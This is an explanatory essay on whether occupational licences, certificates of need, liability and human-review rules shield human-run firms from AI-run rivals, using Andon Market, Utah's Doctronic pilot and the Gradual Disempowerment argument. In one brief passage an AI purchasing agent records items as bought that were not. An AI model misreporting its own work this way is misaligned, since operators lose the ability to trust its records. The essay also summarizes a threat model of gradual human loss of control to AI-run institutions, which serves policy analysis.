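# Licensing, liability and human-decision laws as protection for human-run organizations against AI-run competitors

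## What would it mean for the law to shield a human-run organization?

Most countries allow only licensed people to practise medicine or law, make particular persons pay for harm they cause, and require a human to take part in some decisions. Legislators mostly wrote these rules to protect patients, clients and the public, when only people could do the work. Now that AI systems can run at least simple businesses, the same rules may also protect human-run firms and public agencies from cheaper AI-run rivals. Whether they do depends a good deal on how easily an AI-run rival can comply by hiring a person.

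One very small rival of this kind is Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools). The startup Andon Labs rented the premises for three years, gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to run a profitable shop there, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna chose the stock, branding, prices and opening hours, found an artist to paint a mural, and recruited the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and does the rest of its work by email, by phone and with the card. People do the physical work, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves.

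People at Andon Labs took part in at least one decision at the shop run by the AI agent Luna. A worker there had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until people at the lab asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs everyone in the shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, therefore overstated the role of AI in at least this decision when he said in June 2026 that AI agents were now running real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

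As of August the shop had made sales but no profit. SFGATE visited in September and found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So no one on Union Street needs protection from this competitor yet. But the model that runs its manager, Luna, can change. In August it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December the screen on the shop's counter named the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows.

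### Human-run, AI-run and the range between

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make the operating decisions, even if people own it or sign documents on its behalf. In a human-run organization, people make those decisions, whether or not they use AI tools. Operating decisions are the everyday choices involved in running an organization, such as what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire, which cases to take on and when to make an exception. Andon Market is AI-run by this definition, although people own and staff it and stepped in over the dismissal.

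Many organizations will be harder to classify. Petersson expects top executives to survive with few colleagues beneath them, so even a human-run firm would have few humans. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a speculative history told from the year 2041, explores but does not predict a future in which many companies have a human board and some human employees but almost no people in management. All but two small countries in the story still require human boards of directors, and several places also require human officers, but the people in those posts increasingly let AI systems do much or all of the work. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* goes further and describes an "AI-only firm" with an AI chief executive and no human employees.

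It is hard to tell whether an organization is human-run when a person formally makes the decisions but an AI system supplies the answers. A manager who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning probably isn't really making the decisions, despite having the title and signing each one. For the decisions to be the manager's own, the manager would need to review them meaningfully, with the time, information and authority to change each one. A rough test is whether the organization would do the same things if every recommendation were approved automatically. If it would, it is AI-run, even if its organization chart puts people in charge.

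### The selection argument

Suppose a human-run firm and an AI-run firm offer the same service, but the AI-run firm can provide it more cheaply or faster. Some customers switch. The AI-run firm earns more on each sale, attracts investment, and expands. The human-run firm can cut its prices until it runs out of money, or it can hand more of its own decisions to AI. Either way, human-run organizations do less of the work.

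The outcome is the same even if the managers of the human-run firm are devoted to keeping people in charge and its customers agree in principle, so long as enough customers buy on price. Firms also do not have to fail for this to happen, because an established company can become AI-run one department at a time, under the same name and owners.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base an account of existential risk on this mechanism. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those willing to cede substantial control to AI systems, possibly until they can no longer compete. One reason is that AI systems would make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. Another is that a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, while another instance of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. They also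 note that hiring a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while using an AI system brings few equivalent costs. In this respect, existing law puts human-run firms at a disadvantage before any protective rule is added.

They worry about more than jobs. They argue that firms and states have served human interests tolerably well partly because those institutions needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, leave or refuse an order. Organizations that no longer need people lose that reason to serve them.

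The weak point in the argument is its condition that AI-run organizations be cheaper or better. Selection favours them only where they are, and the evidence from Andon Labs is mixed. After the company's vending machine had operated for a year, Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better, though he is hardly a neutral judge and he conceded that the shop and a café were messier. Another of the company's agents, buying supplies for a Fortune conference, lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson guessed that AI could already completely replace a vending machine business, and that it could do the same for something like Walmart in two years and for health care in five. Lichtenberg attributes these differences to physical unpredictability and the complexity of regulation, not to how intelligent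 the systems are. If that is right, law already accounts for some of the delay.

Factors other than law can also weaken selection against human-run organizations. Some customers want to deal with a person. Some owners, including charities and family firms, will accept a lower return, and a public agency has no customers who can take their business elsewhere. Law differs because it can bind all the competitors in a market at once. A firm that keeps people in charge out of conviction bears the cost alone, but a general legal duty puts the same requirement on its rivals, so the firm loses nothing to them by complying, at least if they are in the same jurisdiction and obey the law.

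Kulveit and colleagues propose rules of this kind: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. But the more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it, and the most powerful economies may end up belonging to countries that did not accept the sacrifice. They conclude that limits on AI influence will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something sturdier.

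Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only reinforcing feedback, where each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and leaves out feedback that slows the process down. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without organized opposition, and expects people to mobilize well before the process has run its course. A law that reserves work for people would be a good example of the brake he has in mind. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider the use of state power to preserve human economic influence. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on changing the law. Both sides therefore allow for pushback but disagree about whether it can last. General theories of society seem unlikely to settle that, but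 the fate of actual statutes might.

### What a rule attaches to

Those statutes work in quite different ways, and the most useful thing to ask about any of them is what it attaches to.

An occupational licence is government permission for an individual to do a kind of work that is illegal without it. Doing that work without a licence is called unauthorized practice. If only humans can hold the licence, an AI-run clinic still needs doctors, but only enough to do the tasks that require a licence, and it can employ them unless another rule forbids it.

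In US states that require a certificate of need, a health care provider must show that an area needs its service before it can open or expand there. This requirement keeps out newcomers, including AI-run ones, though how well certificates and licences have protected incumbents is an empirical question. But the certificate attaches to the facility, so a hospital that already has one could hand its management to AI systems and keep its protected market, while a new clinic run entirely by people might be refused a certificate.

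Some rules apply to the organization itself. They may require a company's directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities, or they may restrict who can own a law firm or a medical practice. These rules bear most directly on who is in charge, but they can also allow AI to manage a company. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that a draft law in Delaware would let AI agents serve as the legally recognized managers of a new type of company.

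A human-decision mandate requires that a person make, review or be able to overturn individual decisions, such as the refusal of an insurance claim. Andon Labs voluntarily followed such a rule when its people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker who had been late. Liability applies after harm has happened. It doesn't keep anyone out of the market and works only through cost, so it protects human-run organizations if AI-run ones cause more harm or find insurance harder to buy. It favours AI-run organizations if they make fewer mistakes.

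Most of these rules protect a human task or a place in the market without specifying who runs the organization. Andon Market hired attendants because a shop needs people to do physical work. An AI-run clinic would hire a physician because the law requires one, and the owner would see the two as similar expenses. The physician would keep a job and a salary, but an AI system would decide the clinic's prices, hours and staffing.

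A legal requirement for human staff still has some value, even by the standards of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a clinic that cannot operate without a hundred doctors depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. This check is weaker if the clinic needs only one person's signature, since it can replace that person.

### A worked example

How much a law shields a human-run firm depends heavily on its details, as an example with invented figures shows. The human-run firm spends $100 to handle a case, such as an appeal against a refused insurance claim, and an AI-run firm spends $20. The legislature then requires a person to review every case that an AI system has worked on, and reviewers cost $120 an hour.

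A 30-minute review adds $60 and brings the AI-run firm's cost to $80, which is still below the human-run firm's, but a 45-minute review adds $90 and brings it to $110, which is above. The two firms' costs are equal when the review takes 40 minutes. In general, the AI-run firm stays cheaper as long as the review takes less than (H − A) / w hours, where H is the human-run firm's cost, A is the AI-run firm's cost before review, and w is the reviewer's hourly cost.

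Once a review is compulsory, its length matters far more than the price of the AI. If the AI's price fell from $20 to nothing, the review length at which the two firms' costs are equal would rise only from 40 minutes to 50. But an AI-run firm that trims a 45-minute review to 35 minutes gets its cost down to $90 and takes the market. The protection therefore depends on ten minutes of review, which an inspector may find hard to verify and which a token review would skip altogether.

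If the law instead replaced the review with a requirement that the firm have one human officer, at $50,000 a year, the officer would add 50 cents to the cost of each case at a firm handling 100,000 cases a year. The rule would stop an AI-run firm with fewer than 625 cases a year, where the officer would cost more than $80 a case. The added cost is negligible for a large AI-run firm, so if the rule protects anyone, it protects large AI-run firms from small ones.

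The human-run firm's managers would adapt, so now suppose it uses the same software, at the same $20 a case. People still decide which cases to take, what to charge and how to handle complaints. Suppose also that their management costs $10 a case more than the AI-run firm's management.

| Rule | Human-run, no AI | Human-run, with AI | AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $30 | $20 |
| 30-minute review of AI work | $100 | $90 | $80 |
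| 45-minute review of AI work | $100 | $120 | $110 |
| One human officer | $100 | $30 | $20.50 |

With no rule at all, the software already cuts the human-run firm's disadvantage from $80 to $10, which helps it more than the 30-minute review did. Once both firms use AI, both pay for the review, so the AI-run firm stays $10 ahead whether the review takes 30 minutes or 45. The 45-minute rule does still protect a human-run firm that works without AI, because it makes the software too expensive to use. Clients then pay $100 for a case that a human-run firm with AI could otherwise have handled for $30.

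A differently worded rule might require no separate review when a professional personally decides the case with the software's help. The human-run firm would still have higher costs than the AI-run firm, which could employ a professional on the same terms. If deciding a case takes 20 minutes, the human-run firm's cost is $20 for the software, $40 for the professional and $10 for management, or $70 in all. That is less than the AI-run firm's $80, but the AI-run firm's cost falls to $60 if it also has a professional decide the case.

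The $10 for human management remains each time. Human managers could earn it back without help from the law if customers will pay that much more to deal with a human-run firm, or if the managers' judgement saves more than it costs. Petersson, for example, thought a human boss would have dismissed Andon Market's late worker much sooner. A tax could also close the gap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue generated by AI, partly to subsidize human participation. In this example, though, both firms generate their revenue with the same AI, so the tax would have to depend on who makes the operating decisions to favour the human-run firm. A tax inspector would struggle to determine that, because both firms would have the same software, the same reviewers and a human officer to sign the return.

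## How well have licences and certificates of need protected incumbents?

Economists have studied for decades how well licences and certificates of need protect the people and firms already in a market. Nearly all of their evidence concerns human rivals, such as unlicensed workers, immigrants, nurses and new hospitals. It applies only partly to AI-run organizations, because they can employ licence holders.

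### How a licence restricts supply

In the United States, state legislatures create most licences, usually through two kinds of statute, as the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, explains. One defines the work that only licensees may do, which health professions call the scope of practice. The other creates a board to run the system and sets its number of seats and its members' qualifications.

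A newcomer to a licensed occupation has to train, gain experience, pass an exam and pay a fee. The fee is usually the smallest barrier. American Action Forum's *FTC Set to Examine Occupational Licensing* puts a doctor's initial fee at $1,801 in California and $35 in Pennsylvania, and both are tiny compared with the cost of medical school. Time is a bigger barrier. A land surveyor needs 16,000 hours of experience in Washington State but 4,000 in Vermont, a difference of about six years of full-time work.

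Professions largely regulate themselves. State statutes require 1,515 of the country's 1,790 licensing boards (85%) to have a majority of current licensees, according to research that American Action Forum cites. Licensees can recognize bad work, which is a good reason to appoint them, but they also earn their living from the occupation to which they control entry.

Supply can tighten well before anyone applies for a licence. From 1980 to 2025, the US population grew by 50% while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%, according to a 2026 article by Gottlieb and Nicholson quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. Those figures leave out osteopathic schools, which also train doctors, so the number of practising doctors is a better guide. The US has 2.7 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group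 of mostly rich countries.

Accountants may have restricted entry to their profession too much for their own good. In 1988 the members of their professional institute voted to raise the education requirement from 120 credit hours to 150, roughly an extra year of university, and the states adopted the rule. A study described by American Action Forum found that the change cut the number of first-time exam candidates by 15%, with no discernible effect on candidates' writing skills or on how long they stayed in public accounting. The number of first-time candidates fell by a third between 2016 and 2021. Utah, Virginia and Ohio have since dropped the 150-hour rule. A shortage of accountants could make customers and legislators more willing to accept a substitute, including software.

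For *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) built a database of laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They estimate that licensing requirements covered about 5% of US workers in 1950 and cover over 20% today, and that new laws account for most of the increase. The share of workers with a licence ranges from 14% to 27% across the states, according to the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that campaigns against licensing. American Action Forum reports that 71% of health practitioners and technicians and 62% of people in legal occupations had a licence in 2024, compared with 8% of production workers.

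### Effects on pay, employment and quality

The median licensed worker in the US earned $25.00 an hour and the median unlicensed worker $18.80, according to Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers*, which used nearly two years of data from a large government survey. Much of the gap is explained by licensed workers being older and better educated on average. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) collected surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones.

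Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to isolate the effect of licensing by using differences between state laws. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't. They measured the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state, and tested whether pay and employment were different where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. The method works only if the differences in licensing are more or less arbitrary. If states tend to license occupations that already pay well locally, the results will overstate the effect of licensing on pay.

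"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" found that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. These figures imply that total hours of work fall by about 27% (0.71 × 1.03 ≈ 0.73) and total pay by about 16% (0.73 × 1.15 ≈ 0.84). So licensing seems to protect the pay of the people who remain in the occupation, but it looks like a poor way to keep many people in work.

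Kleiner and Soltas also estimated how licensing affects workers and customers, based on whether workers enter or leave the occupation and whether customers spend more or less on the service. They estimate that licensing reduces the total value workers and customers get from an occupation by an average of 12%, and that workers bear 70% of this loss. Workers lose even though licensing raises wages, because the higher wages make up for only about 60% of what the required training costs them. Carollo and colleagues note that most licensing statutes include some exemption for people already doing the job, so incumbents can avoid much of that cost. Licensing therefore mainly benefits people who are in the occupation when the licence is introduced, at the expense of later entrants.

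Mass immigration from Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is probably the closest historical parallel to a sudden supply of cheaper rivals. Carollo and colleagues predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state, based on where earlier migrants from the same countries had settled and what work they did. States were more likely to regulate occupations that faced more of this competition. The predictions closely matched the actual growth in immigrant workers before regulation but were less accurate afterwards, which suggests that the rules kept some newcomers out.

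The parallel is imperfect because those immigrants had to qualify for licences themselves. Training requirements would not hold back AI systems in the same way, because a company could copy any system that passed the exam. Any protection from AI comes from the rule that a licence holder must be a person.

The wage gain can even put human-run firms further behind their AI-run competitors. In the earlier invented example, a human-run firm without AI spent $100 on a case, while an AI-run firm spent $20 plus $60 for a half-hour human review. Suppose that the human-run firm's whole cost is its workers' pay, and that a licence raises their pay and the reviewer's by 15%. The human-run firm's cost rises to $115 and the AI-run firm's to $89, so the gap widens from $20 to $26.

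There is also a serious case that licences protect the public. Patients often can't tell a good doctor from a bad one until it is too late, and a builder's mistake can injure a passer-by. Carollo and colleagues found that states were more likely to license occupations in which errors have serious consequences, and generally licensed them earlier. Customers seem to value licences too. In the occupations that Kleiner and Soltas studied, customers' greater willingness to pay offset 80% of the increase in prices.

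There is less direct evidence on quality. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists earlier studies, including one that found fewer problems with real estate brokers under licensing, another that found no effect on complaints about estate agents, and a mixed result for dentists. American Action Forum cites a comparison of Yelp ratings in which stricter licensing was not associated with better service in seven of nine cases. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, cites Johnson's review in the Winter 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* for the view that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers.

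The strongest evidence against licensing comes from jobs where the case for protecting the public is weak, and it does not justify the same conclusion about doctors and lawyers. Every state licenses both professions, so there is no unlicensed state to compare them with, and Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about them. They do find that customers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that a licence raises willingness to pay by 50%, enough for its benefits to exceed its costs. This estimate is an extrapolation, but it is the opposite of their result for dental assistants and opticians.

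AI might change that case, because licensing uses a person's training as a proxy for the quality of their work. A regulator can test an AI system on thousands of cases before it is used on patients, which nobody can do with a newly qualified doctor. If the tests are good, the regulator has less need to rely on a proxy.

### Certificates of need

Anyone who meets the requirements for a licence can get one. But a certificate of need can keep out a competent provider, because the regulator mainly judges whether the service is needed, not the provider's qualifications (Cavanaugh, 2026, *CON Quarterly*). Some states require similar certificates for moving companies and taxi services, but they are used mainly in health care.

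New York introduced the first certificate-of-need programme for health care in 1964, and more than twenty states followed over the next decade, according to Becker's ASC's *7 points on CON regulations over the years*. In 1974 Congress made some federal health funding conditional on having such a programme, and every state except Louisiana complied. To control costs, legislators limited the number of beds and machines, because they feared that hospitals with more of them would find ways to use them and bill insurers and the government.

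Congress dropped the requirement in 1986. The following year, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, wrote in comments on a Hawaii bill that there was no evidence the certificate-of-need process had controlled costs (quoted in Americans for Prosperity, 2025). Yet most states kept their laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 35 states and Washington, D.C. that still have certificate-of-need laws, according to Becker's ASC's *The states quietly making it harder to open a new ASC*. That is consistent with the 15 full repeals by December 2025 reported in The Daily Economy's *Certificate-of-Need Laws Still Fail Patients*. The Cicero Institute's *Certificate of Need Playbook* (2025), which argues for repeal, counts 41 states, probably because it includes states that have dropped most of the programme but still regulate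 a few services.

Opponents' evidence on entry is less clear than they suggest when they say that certificates raise costs, reduce access and make care worse. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *CON Quarterly* describes research on one state where the number of home health agencies doubled in the decade after repeal. This suggests that the certificate had been keeping agencies out, although some of the growth might have happened anyway. The number of outpatient surgery centres rose only in line with the population. The foundation, which opposes these laws, takes this to mean that the state needed repeal to keep up with demand, but it could equally mean that the certificate hadn't been holding surgery centres back much.

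The Cicero Institute says that the FTC and academics found higher costs for all payers and worse results for patients soon after 1974. Such findings are hard to interpret, because states that keep certificates differ in many other ways from states that repeal them. The FTC staff's narrower conclusion, that certificates had not been shown to save money, is easier to accept, and it also undermines the original reason for them.

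Supporters now tend to give other reasons for certificates of need, such as the conditions states can attach to them. *Repeal or Retool?*, by Pitsor and Parham, gives several examples. When a hospital serving poor patients in Illinois asked for approval to close, the state made it keep some services in the surrounding low-income area. Delaware, North Carolina and Virginia require facilities to offer help to patients who can't pay. The implied reasoning is that a hospital with fewer competitors can afford to treat more people at a loss. But a state can impose the same duties without limiting entry. Tennessee's new law will replace certificates for most acute care hospitals with a licence that requires them to provide charity care and treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026).

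Federal money helped spread certificate-of-need laws in 1974 and is now helping to end them. By May 2026 nearly half of the 35 states that have them had told the federal government they planned to loosen or abolish them, HFMA reports. In April the FTC warned Tennessee legislators that failing to speed up repeal could jeopardise the state's application for a federal rural health programme, according to Becker's ASC's *What's going on at the FTC?*. Governor Bill Lee signed the bill in May, and the requirements expire in July 2030.

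Tennessee also shows why the order of repeal matters. Ballad Health, a hospital system formed by a merger in 2018, holds a separate state certificate that shields the merger from antitrust law in return for state supervision. The original bills would have ended that supervision two years before ending the certificates of need that kept rival hospitals out. The FTC (2026) warned in a letter to a state representative that letting the merger certificate expire when there were no competing hospitals would free a monopolist from both supervision and antitrust enforcement. The legislature then reworked the bills.

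Certificates of need would probably do little to stop a clinic that is only software. State reviews usually cover major capital spending, new facilities and extra capacity in a given area, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Repeal or Retool?*. A service that patients talk to on their phones doesn't need to build facilities or buy scanners. It also has no obvious service area, so a regulator would struggle to judge whether a particular city needed it.

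A legislature could still extend the certificate requirement to software clinics. Some states have required certificates for home health agencies even though their staff work in patients' homes, so the law can regulate a service as well as a building. Existing certificates would also continue to protect hospitals' scanners and operating theatres, and the software clinic would have to send patients to those hospitals, which might bring them more business. Consultations, where licences are the main barrier, would be the most exposed to competition. Medical licensing law determines whether an AI system may prescribe without a doctor.

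### Why repeal is rare

Carollo and colleagues found that states seldom repealed licensing requirements and were much more likely to tighten lighter rules. More than half of the policies that only protected a job title or required registration eventually became full licences. Economists' objections have made little difference. Licensing has expanded a great deal in the 60 years since Milton Friedman devoted a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* to it, as the host observes in the Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026). Louisiana did abolish its florist licence, according to The Daily Economy's *Hope for Some Sanity on Licensing Reform*, but it still licenses interior designers.

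Other professions can slowly take over some of the work. Nurse practitioners, whose role dates from the 1960s, have advanced training and do much of what a family doctor does. More than half of the states now let them practise without a doctor's supervision or a formal agreement with one. They won this independence state by state, through decades of legislative fights. FTC staff commented on bills about advanced practice nurses in Missouri in 2014, West Virginia in 2016, Pennsylvania in 2018 and Kansas in 2020, among others.

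In January 2026, Edwards (2026), acting director of the FTC's policy office, wrote to a Mississippi state senator about a bill that would let certified nurse midwives deliver the babies of low-risk mothers without a "collaboration practice agreement" with a doctor. Edwards objected that such agreements let doctors control whether and when a competitor may enter. Advanced practice nurses also tend to charge less, and expert bodies have judged them safe when working within their training. Edwards urged the senator to consider the financial incentives of the bill's opponents.

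Doctors kept their licence but lost exclusive control of some tasks in this way. Over half a century, other licensed professions with their own schools, exams and associations gained the right to do them too. An AI company could follow the same path by asking for permission to do one narrow task at a time. It might move much faster because it would not need to train a new generation of workers for each step.

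Antitrust law can also weaken a licence. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a board on which practising dentists held most of the seats. The board had sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Dentists had complained to the board about these competitors, mostly about their low prices rather than harm to customers.

A state can restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law, and the board claimed the same immunity. Others have that immunity only if the state clearly expresses the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises it, according to the FTC's letter to the Ohio Supreme Court (FTC, 2026). The US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession needs this supervision, which the board did not have.

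The ruling matters because so many boards are set up the same way, and few states "even arguably supervise" theirs, according to research that American Action Forum quotes. An AI company that receives a threatening letter from such a board could sue it. But the ruling doesn't change licensing statutes, so if a legislature has clearly reserved a task to dentists, the state can still enforce that in court.

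Lawyers are better protected. State supreme courts usually decide who may practise law, and the US Supreme Court has held that a state supreme court acting in that role is itself immune from antitrust law (Melamid 2026, *Law School Cartel?*). The FTC therefore wrote to the courts of Tennessee and Ohio in 2026 instead of suing them. It asked both to rely less on the American Bar Association (ABA), the main lawyers' organization, whose approval a law school has generally needed before its graduates could sit the bar exam. In the Tennessee letter, the FTC argued that the ABA's standards raise the cost of legal education and limit the number of lawyers. Texas and Florida had already ended their formal reliance on the ABA, and Ohio was proposing to do so.

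Letters take few resources, which may be part of their appeal. An FTC official said in June that the agency had renewed its focus on licensing but that federal resources for this work were still limited, according to Wilts (2026), in *US FTC again targeting occupation-licensing barriers, official says*. The letters on midwives and law schools argue for letting more people into the professions, not for letting AI systems hold licences. If they succeed, they could help human-run firms compete against AI-run ones, because having more midwives and lawyers should lower the price of their work, and human-run firms generally use more of that work per case than AI-run firms do.

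### Taxi medallions and the difference between repeal and bypass

New York's yellow cabs lost most of their protection without any law being repealed. A medallion is a permit attached to a cab that lets it pick up people who hail it in the street. The city limited the number to a little under 14,000, so a newcomer generally had to buy one from an existing owner. The price reflected how much buyers valued the protection. Medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014. By 2018 some sold for less than $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one could not repay their loans.

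Uber arrived in New York in 2011. It and its rivals used for-hire vehicles, a separate legal category of car that passengers book in advance and that the city did not then cap. Yellow cabs kept their exclusive right to street hails in the busiest parts of Manhattan, but that right was worth much less once passengers could book a car on their phones in seconds. Ride-hailing vehicles already far outnumbered yellow cabs when the city limited new ones in 2018.

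Ride-hailing drivers still needed a for-hire driver's licence from the city, so Uber worked with licensed drivers but avoided the limit on cabs. In much the same way, an AI-run clinic would comply with medical licensing by employing a doctor and avoid needing a certificate of need by not building a facility.

Incumbents can usually see a repeal coming because someone has to introduce a bill. They can oppose it, and if they lose they may still win a delay, as Tennessee's hospitals did when they got four years. Medallion owners had no comparable vote to fight, and by the time the danger was obvious, their rivals had many customers who would have objected to losing the service. The medallion remained in law but no longer kept these rivals out, so the finding that states seldom repeal licences is weak evidence of how long the protection lasts.

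How easily a firm can bypass a rule depends partly on how the rule defines the protected work. The medallion protected only one way of finding passengers, so firms could use new technology to find them another way. Medical licensing laws usually define the work by its function, such as diagnosing or treating disease, so delivering a diagnosis in a new way doesn't obviously avoid them. A firm would have a better chance arguing that its product gives general health information, not diagnoses. If regulators accept that and patients treat the information as a diagnosis anyway, doctors could lose those patients despite keeping their exclusive right to diagnose.

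## Can an AI service practise medicine without a licensed human?

By default, no US state allows an AI service to practise medicine without a licensed human. State laws reserve diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs to licensed people, so a company whose software did either on its own would be engaging in unauthorized practice. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work*, legislators and regulators wrote Utah's medical rules on the assumption that a licensed human would do the work. Other states' rules are similar. However, Utah now lets a few companies test how much of a doctor's work software can do, while several other states have passed laws to stop software from doing that work.

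Some states add a second barrier, a ban on the corporate practice of medicine. It stops an ordinary company from practising medicine and, in the stricter states, from employing doctors to do so. Doctors have to own the practice. The usual justification is that a manager with no medical training shouldn't be able to overrule a doctor for profit. This is probably the medical rule that comes closest to protecting human-run organizations, because it restricts who controls the practice and not just who performs a task.

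Where only doctors may own a medical practice, investors have long used a workaround. A doctor owns the practice on paper, and a separate management company supplies the premises, staff, software and billing for a fee. An AI-run management company could sign the same contract. The doctor could in theory end the contract, but might then have no premises, staff or software.

### Utah agrees not to enforce the ban

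Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox, which lets it grant temporary, supervised exemptions from some rules. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign each exemption, which covers one company, one product and a limited period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In medicine, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

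The first medical exemption went to Doctronic, a company that already offered a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. Doctronic's AI may authorize a pharmacist to renew a patient's existing prescription. If Doctronic keeps to the agreed safeguards, the Division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against it for these renewals, but patients who are harmed can still sue.

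Utah left the ban in place and agreed not to enforce it against one company, Doctronic, for one task, rather than licensing the AI. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

A doctor's name still appears on every prescription. Federal law probably requires this, because pharmacists may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law, and Utah can't waive federal law. But the named doctor may have very little involvement in the case. The Division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named on these renewals, provided the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which seems inconsistent with an agreement not to enforce some of them.

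### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside company, and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose from the photograph. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a human clinician.

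Otherwise it asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment is working, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better 36.1% of the time. The results are respectable, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different job from noticing that a patient should stop a drug they have taken for years.

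The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacist and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample, which Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts at about 10%. The pilot could originally leave phase one after 250 renewals in total. The office later raised the requirement to 250 for each group of drugs, and it must still approve the move to phase two.

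Doctronic's costs depend heavily on the phase. Mondaq gives the price of a renewal as $4. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour (an assumed figure), $4 buys 80 seconds of it, so Doctronic loses money on any phase-one renewal that takes a doctor longer to review. When doctors check only one renewal in ten, the fees from all ten pay for about 13 minutes on the one they check. Only in the later phases could Doctronic easily undercut a doctor's office while still reviewing cases with care.

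It had not reached them by November 2026. Tanner (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request ten months after the launch. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, so the office has presumably extended it.

Early results were reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and the reviewing clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had put off measuring most of them until later phases.

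Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, prepared for a discussion with the state's medical board, add that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. Too much caution is a safe kind of error, but it sends more patients to human doctors and so reduces the savings.

### The medical board asks the state to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). All eleven were doctors or physician assistants. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision that considers the dose, side effects, interactions with newer drugs and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they wrote, a patient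 may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

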